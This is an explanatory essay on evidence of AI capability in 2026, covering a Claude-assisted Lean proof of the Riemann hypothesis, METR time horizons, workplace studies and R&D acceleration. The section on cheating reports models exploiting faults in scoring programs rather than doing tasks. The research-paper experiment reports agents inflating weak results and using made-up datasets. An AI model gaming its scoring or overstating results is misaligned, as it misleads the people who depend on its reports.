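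The written proof also does not correspond to the version OpenAI produced in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen reported this in a paper comparing the two, which Torres (2026) describes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The theorem may still be true, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough to establish it, but that would not support the written proof.

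On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without an outside force. Torres says that Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, described their proof as readable but incomplete.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Torres reports that *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, noted that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of the results.

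A person can supply few ideas in a single prompt, so the results that pass checking will be better evidence of independent work by the model than a proof that an expert spent months prompting a model to produce. Calculating a success rate would still require the number of prompts that failed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

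The sum has a finite value when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for any x above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the formula limits the error to about 1.1 million. Many theorems in number theory assume the hypothesis or its generalised form, so nobody could have overlooked a proof in an old journal, as Bloom had overlooked solutions to some of Erdős's problems.

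In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new result on a related question and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. The code also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization,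 which promotes Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, endorsed the statement.

#### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge was unusually well prepared. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he graduated top of his class at Harvard, took a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton and said after leaving Harvard that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in July he had posted a Claude-generated solution to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem.

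He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method puts a limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. Derivatives can be used to detect the repeats. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2, and its first and second derivatives are also zero there. But whole numbers can't be differentiated in this way, so the method doesn't carry over to ordinary primes.

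Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified case, and that he guided the project to the corresponding situation for the real problem. There he and Claude replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift partly fills the role of a repeated zero. He singles out the length of the chain as Claude's contribution. For a calculation about primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. He says that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", in a passage reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

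Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes that blog, notes that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with an argument from OpenAI's October release. If the timeline is right, part of the result came from another company's AI.

This account is the main evidence for the division of labour, and it comes from an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic product. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cites a footnote in which Alpöge says he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warns that his description of them, which paraphrases a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". His account is therefore more reliable on what he contributed than on how Claude found the rest.

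In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), asks how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power. His guess is "surely some of both". An experiment could separate the two by giving other number theorists the same model and budget, and by giving Alpöge a weaker model. This would be expensive, and nobody can now do it on this problem with people who haven't heard that Stepanov's method works.

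Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is much better documented. In August, a team of Claude agents translated the known proof into Lean in eleven days, producing about six billion tokens. Anthropic says that humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The run shows that Claude can do a large amount of technical work with little supervision, which makes Alpöge's account more believable. But the agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's published proof and built on existing Lean projects, so they didn't need a new idea of the kind the Riemann hypothesis needed.

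#### What the computers checked

A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a program to test against fixed rules of logic. The program that does this is called the kernel. It ignores how famous the theorem is and how plausible the argument sounds, so persuasive writing can't get a gap past it. The remaining risks are that the code proves the wrong statement, relies on a hidden assumption or takes advantage of a bug. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had published four questions that anyone should ask about an AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four:

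| Question | How they answered it | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib | A statement that looks right but is easier to prove |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib | A changed definition, such as a "zeta function" with no zeros |
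| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | A false step that one faulty checker lets through |

The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib the year before, so Alpöge did not write the definition that his proof had to satisfy.

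In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists the checks he ran at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption in the 17 million lines. A separately written checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, comes with its own formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound.

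Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help operate the checkers, but Claude did not assess its own work. The results come from ordinary programs that anyone can run on the same file, and other people have done so. The proof could now be wrong only if several programs, written independently and in different languages, all missed the same error.

The certificate is thus about as strong as evidence in mathematics gets, but it shows only that the theorem follows. It would be the same whether Claude had written every line alone or Alpöge had dictated the entire argument. In their statement, the communities congratulate Alpöge but don't mention Claude, how many attempts failed, or how much computing they took.

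#### How far people understand the proof

Alpöge wrote that an English version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

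He was soon proved right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers his team used accepted the shorter proof. The length of the first version was therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the mathematics.

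The shortened program does not yet explain the proof to human readers. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical terms. It proves none of the thirteen outright. The Lean code establishes the theorem, but Rubinstein's account in ordinary mathematical language still lacked the hardest steps.

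IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete account that people could read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

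No one yet understands the proof, which is a loss for mathematics but has little bearing on whether Claude showed intelligence in finding it. If anything, this makes the proof harder to attribute to a person. But it also makes the proof's originality harder to assess, because judging how new an idea is requires knowing what the idea is.

### Forecasts and reactions

Hardly anyone expected the proof in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 a week before the proof. Tao suggested about a month before the announcement that it might take until 2050. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost an even-odds bet that no proof would appear by the end of 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

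Surprise suggests that people had underestimated AI in mathematics, but it doesn't show how much they had underestimated it elsewhere. The choice of problem is more informative. Critics could reasonably suspect that earlier successes came from famous problems that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz argues that this suspicion no longer holds, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good reply to the charge of picking targets after the fact, but number theory in general may still suit these models, since a proof there is either valid or not.

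James Maynard of Oxford, a winner of the Fields Medal, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expected the proof to stand and thought that distilling its ideas would take years. He titled his post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", a dig at the phrase Emily Bender and her co-authors used in 2021 for language models that string words together without meaning. Tao was more interested in how well people understood the result. He placed the Lean-only proof at the far end of a scale that began with proofs a person can read.

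Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. His former student Alessandro Masullo had spent years on a 940-page proof without AI, and a colleague posted the unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge's note. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Persiflage rejected Conrad's criticism. He wrote that mathematicians used to get a proof and an understanding of it together, but can now get one without the other. He first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a library shelf, then agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive. He admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

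These results weaken some of the older sceptical arguments more than others. In 2023 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected that models couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers. That example now looks like a poor guide to what the technology could never do in mathematics. Marcus's broader complaint about hallucination and reliability is less affected, because Lean rejects every wrong attempt before anyone sees it. A model that produced nonsense nine times out of ten could still have contributed to this proof, but it would be dangerous in a job where nobody could tell which answer was right.

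### Old methods in a new combination

Some people discount these results because the models recombined existing methods. This objection is partly fair in the Navier–Stokes case, where the AI used an approach that two living mathematicians had invented for problems of this kind. The Riemann proof also relies heavily on earlier work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

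But a standard that excluded recombinations of existing ideas would exclude almost every important proof. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem through a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, two subjects that other people had developed. Tao had said in March, in an interview that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes, that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. On that view, a combination can be what makes a proof valuable.

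The objection is more useful as a question about how hard the combination was to see. If an expert who had all the pieces would have seen how to join them in an afternoon, the combination is routine. Stepanov's method had been available since 1969, and generations of number theorists knew that it had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so joining it to theta lifts was far from routine. It is less certain how much of the credit belongs to Claude, since Alpöge says that he brought the project to the right place and that OpenAI's October results helped him see how to proceed. If his account is accurate, Claude's proposal about the length of the chain looks like a real mathematical idea, though one within a plan that a person had largely set.

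Bubeck's most demanding test for GPT-4 was to prove a theorem that no human could prove, which he said would leave "no ambiguity". People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so it fits that description about as well as any theorem could, but the result was still ambiguous because a human took part.

### An enzyme system and four years of work

Credit is harder still to assign in laboratory science. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. *The New York Times* covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific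 discovery on its own?*

If the group is right, the text that people gave Claude already contained some of the discovery. Claude may still have added something, such as an interpretation that the researchers had missed, but the system's novelty would tell us little about what Claude could have found alone. An open problem loses its advantage as a test once someone gives the model part of an unpublished answer, even if the problem is still open to the rest of the world.

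The best evidence in this dispute would be a dated record of what the group supplied, what Claude proposed and which experiments came afterwards. Lean cannot check whether an enzyme does what a paper claims. That requires experiments, which take people, equipment and time. The dispute is weak evidence against Claude's ability in biology, but it is a good reason not to count the enzyme as an independent discovery.

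### Does mathematical depth imply breadth?

Understanding AI suggests that a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis might not be able to plan a wedding, though a person who proved it almost certainly could. Such abilities tend to go together in people, but models' benchmark scores come mostly from programming and academic subjects, so they can't establish that the same is true of models.

The way developers train reasoning models is a reason for caution, since rewarding DeepSeek-R1 only for checkable answers left it poor at writing. Mathematics with Lean is the extreme case of a checkable field, because a model can try an argument, get an exact verdict and try again, millions of times if someone pays for it. A task such as planning a wedding allows only one attempt, and the guests may disagree about whether it went well.

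Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues from much the same observation that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", a category that includes making AI better at building AI. He and the doubters at Understanding AI both expect rapid progress on tasks where a computer can score the result. They disagree about how much important work can be scored this way, and about whether ability gained on such tasks will carry over to others.

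The proof shows some breadth within mathematics. It combines many parts of number theory that few people master at once, and Alpöge says that Claude was comfortable in areas where he was not. This is much broader than a chess program's skill at one game. But the proof would not raise a model's mathematics score on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale, where GPT-5 already had full marks.

Writing is a useful comparison because models are trained on even more prose than mathematics, but no program can check whether the prose they write is good. In the weekly roundup that reported the shortened proof, thezvi described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper told her followers that getting models to write good prose was very hard, while Hendrycks called a new Google model great at it. A few people's impressions would not settle the question even if they agreed. In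 a better test, editors would choose between human and AI work on assignments fixed in advance, without knowing which was which. Researchers would then check whether the models that improved most at proofs had also improved most at prose.

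## Performance in real work

Unlike a proof in Lean, most paid work can't be checked by a program. The instructions may be vague, and much of the job may be finding out what the client wants. People on both sides of the argument therefore want to know how models do on long, untidy tasks. Enthusiasts point out that models have little room left to improve on many short tests, while sceptics object that models gain most from having read something similar when a question is short and has one right answer. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

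### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this kind in 2025. Its researchers combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. According to Second Thoughts, one set has 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The blog emptysqua.re gives the example of making a Python program run faster on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

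METR then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β determines how sharply the model's chance of success falls each time t doubles. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which the formula gives a one-half chance of success. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, but it uses human time instead of an abstract measure of difficulty. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, so a model might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

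METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. In 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about 3 hours at 80%. An employer who gave the model three-hour tasks could expect it to fail about one in five, and might not know which ones.

Those two figures determine the rest of the curve. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the formula gives about 27 minutes for 95% success and 4 minutes for 99%. An office manager who wants a task done right 99 times in 100 would therefore find the model much less capable than the 16-hour figure suggests. Earlier models also had much shorter horizons at higher success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five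 hours*.

Mythos Preview has a 50% chance of completing 16 hours' worth of work, but its chance is 80% only for work of about 3 hours. Mistakes that build up over a long task can't explain all of this gap. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour's worth of work, the 80% figure would be about 5 hours. Some fairly short tasks must therefore be hard for the model for reasons other than length.

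The statistician William Fithian found a related problem with the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but the assumption worked fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but it can't explain the growth from half an hour to 16 hours. It also means that the 4-minute and 27-minute figures for Mythos Preview are only rough guides.

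#### Too few long tasks, and cheating

METR has few tasks that take people longer than a working day, and it considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A model that solves nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive, since a single attempt at a month-long task costs a month's pay. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

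Cheating is another problem. A model that can run code may find the program that scores its work and exploit a fault in it instead of doing the task. METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the researchers leave those attempts out. With a curve as steep as Mythos Preview's, the difference between 40% and 70% would change the horizon by a factor of more than four.

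An employer would count all three cheating attempts as failures. It is harder to decide whether they show a lack of ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding the fault may have taken some skill.

### From test tasks to a research office

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer usually has to be able to score them. OpenAI has published figures on what happens when its own researchers give agents, which are models that can act through software, their everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the agents finish a task on their own:

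| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The futurist Ramez Naam considers this kind of data much better evidence than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks. He calculates that the 80%-success horizon of OpenAI's agents on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

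The gap in success rates is large. Mythos Preview managed about 80% of METR's three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents managed fewer than half of the tasks in that range, even several months later. But three hours may not represent the same amount of work in both cases. METR mostly timed people who were new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher who estimates three hours may be thinking of a colleague who has worked with the same code for years. A newcomer might need several days for the same task. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement.

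Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can hand over two days of ordinary work. But success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months and success on the longer ones nearly tripled, so the same data are poor evidence that progress has stalled. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

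OpenAI produced all of these numbers, and no outsider has audited them. The company sells coding agents and says it is close to automating parts of research, so a modest success rate is more believable than a high one would have been.

### Whole projects

A three-hour task is only part of most jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Each agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

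This result was striking because models were already winning gold medals in mathematics. But the judging was all or nothing, so small failure rates compound, as they do in the Towers of Hanoi. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would pass only 12% of the time. The score showed that agents could not replace freelancers in 2025, but it didn't measure how much of each job they could do. It also predates the agents behind OpenAI's October figures by a year, which is a long time in this field.

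#### Two research papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take over a whole research project. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Because the findings were not online, an agent could neither look them up nor have learned them in training. The agent received the main question of each paper and tried to answer it in a paper of its own, which the original researchers then reviewed as they would a conference submission.

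The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments and full access to the web. They did all the engineering without human help, and their starting ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But the reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Over dozens of revisions, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also exceeded the length limit. They finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although neither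 paper met the agents' own standard.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and got nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the original harness caused them, but two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS reviewing is itself unreliable, as two committees that reviewed the same submissions for the conference disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But chance is a less likely explanation for scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from people who had spent months on the same question.

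The rejections alone are weak evidence about general intelligence, because most adults couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either. How the agents failed is more informative. An ordinary, conscientious person can keep to a page limit, notice that there are two days left and use them to fix a problem that several reviewers have pointed out. The agents were excellent programmers but lacked these modest abilities, which matter in almost any long job.

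The result also has to be reconciled with the Riemann proof a few months later. For that proof, Claude had a mathematician to choose the approach and Lean to reject every mistake, while the agents in this experiment had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. The experiment also used older models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer ones.

### More code than software

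If agents are good at engineering but poor at deciding what is worth doing, companies should end up with much more code but only slightly more useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found roughly this in 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

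The three numbers measure different things. A release may wait for testing, legal approval or a manager's decision, even if the code was written quickly. Downloads depend on how much time users have, which programmers' new tools don't increase. The gap between code and releases is therefore some evidence that AI does only part of a developer's job, but the lack of extra downloads is weak evidence about what AI can do.

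The time needed for checking can also make the same model very useful in one office and useless in another. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent does it correctly 80% of the time. If someone can check the result in half an hour and redo the failures, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 hours of human time, so the agent saves nearly two-thirds of the work. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. A model can therefore be quite capable and still have weak economic effects, especially in work that is hard to check. Companies also take time to learn which tasks are easy enough to check.

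METR has run two experiments to measure whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first, in early 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The second experiment began in August 2025. For developers who had also taken part in the first, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimated cut was 4%, and the interval again included zero.

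Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the second experiment probably underestimated the benefit of AI. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these may well have been the people it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once. The experiment that would best isolate the effect of AI is becoming hard to run because developers like the tools so much. Their enthusiasm is not reliable evidence that the tools save time, since developers in the first experiment were also enthusiastic even though AI slowed them down.

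### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Claude's success rate on its least clearly specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

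Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For example, if engineers spend half their time coding and the other half deciding what to build, talking to colleagues and interpreting results, even instant coding could only double the speed at which they finish projects. In a discussion that Thomas Kwa of METR started about the figure, one participant suggested that engineers now try out many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

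Anthropic has also reported that Claude could make a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, up from about 3 times a year earlier. The size of such a speedup depends on how good the code was at the start, because code that nobody has tuned leaves an agent plenty of easy improvements to find. People had already found the easy improvements in NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made its training 33 times as fast, and that METR put the human effort at about 16 hours for each further 1%. AI agents had made only small contributions.

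The largest reported productivity gains come from staff surveys. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Some months earlier, the company had reported a figure of about 4 for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this earlier figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI completely if its technical staff could instead do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Redwood, which does research on AI safety, considered this very unlikely.

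### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR's researchers saw surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and records of computing power and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the cause.

They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025 its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so that the company made about two years' progress in one. Other ways of doing the calculation gave other answers:

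| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

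The third and fourth rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They suggest that the acceleration is probably real but that the exact number deserves little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reservations from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

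METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised that to 1.9 times. This is a large effect on a whole company, but it is far below 12 times. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the organisation.

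Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing the evidence would give other companies a road map for going faster. METR does not accept payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models.

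There are some reasons to trust the finding anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. METR also went further than Anthropic, which had said publicly in August that its models were not yet speeding up its research enough to cross a warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models already had. Ajeya Cotra goes further still in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

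Employees told METR that the AI mainly assisted human researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This detail matters most for the question of general intelligence, because a faster team of people and AI doesn't show how well the AI would do without the people. Spreadsheets also made accountants much faster, though they couldn't run an accounts department and did far less of the work than Claude does. The rejected papers are better evidence of how well AI works without people. The two results are compatible, since an agent that does excellent engineering but has poor judgement would help a researcher who supplies the judgement.

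### Learning on the job

A new employee is often slow in the first week and much better after six months, having learned where things are, what the boss expects and which mistakes to avoid. The imagined office system that forgets every conversation would not improve in this way. Research on giving models the ability to learn on the job is called continual learning, and *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the trend, lists it as an open problem whose solution could make models much more useful to researchers.

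METR's time horizons hardly measure the advantage that people gain from experience on the job. Each task is self-contained and new to the model, as it was to most of the people METR timed, so the model is compared with people on their first day. This may partly explain why agents look so much better on METR's tasks than on work at OpenAI.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that notes can replace some of that experience. But the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had access to written instructions and a record of their own work, and they still drifted from the rules over six days. They had trouble acting on information they already had, which a larger memory would not fix.

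Nobody has shown that keeping notes can't work, and newer agents have come out since that experiment. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent and a newly hired person the same job for three months. The agent could keep any notes, but the model would not be retrained. The researchers would then compare how much each had improved between the first month and the third on new tasks that depended on what they had learned in the office.

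## Whether intelligence can be inferred from behaviour

An employer who has watched a new colleague work well for three months doesn't need to look inside the colleague's head to conclude that they are intelligent. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that machines deserve the same treatment. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with yes. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on both philosophy and data science. Their argument has four premises:

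1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. People infer it in one another from behaviour, such as conversation and problem-solving.
3. Fairness requires the same standard for machines.
4. Current LLMs meet that standard.

If all four are true, current LLMs have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues use the term to mean enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, with humans as the clearest example of "enough" and a pocket calculator as a clear example of too little. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, says they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of any human.

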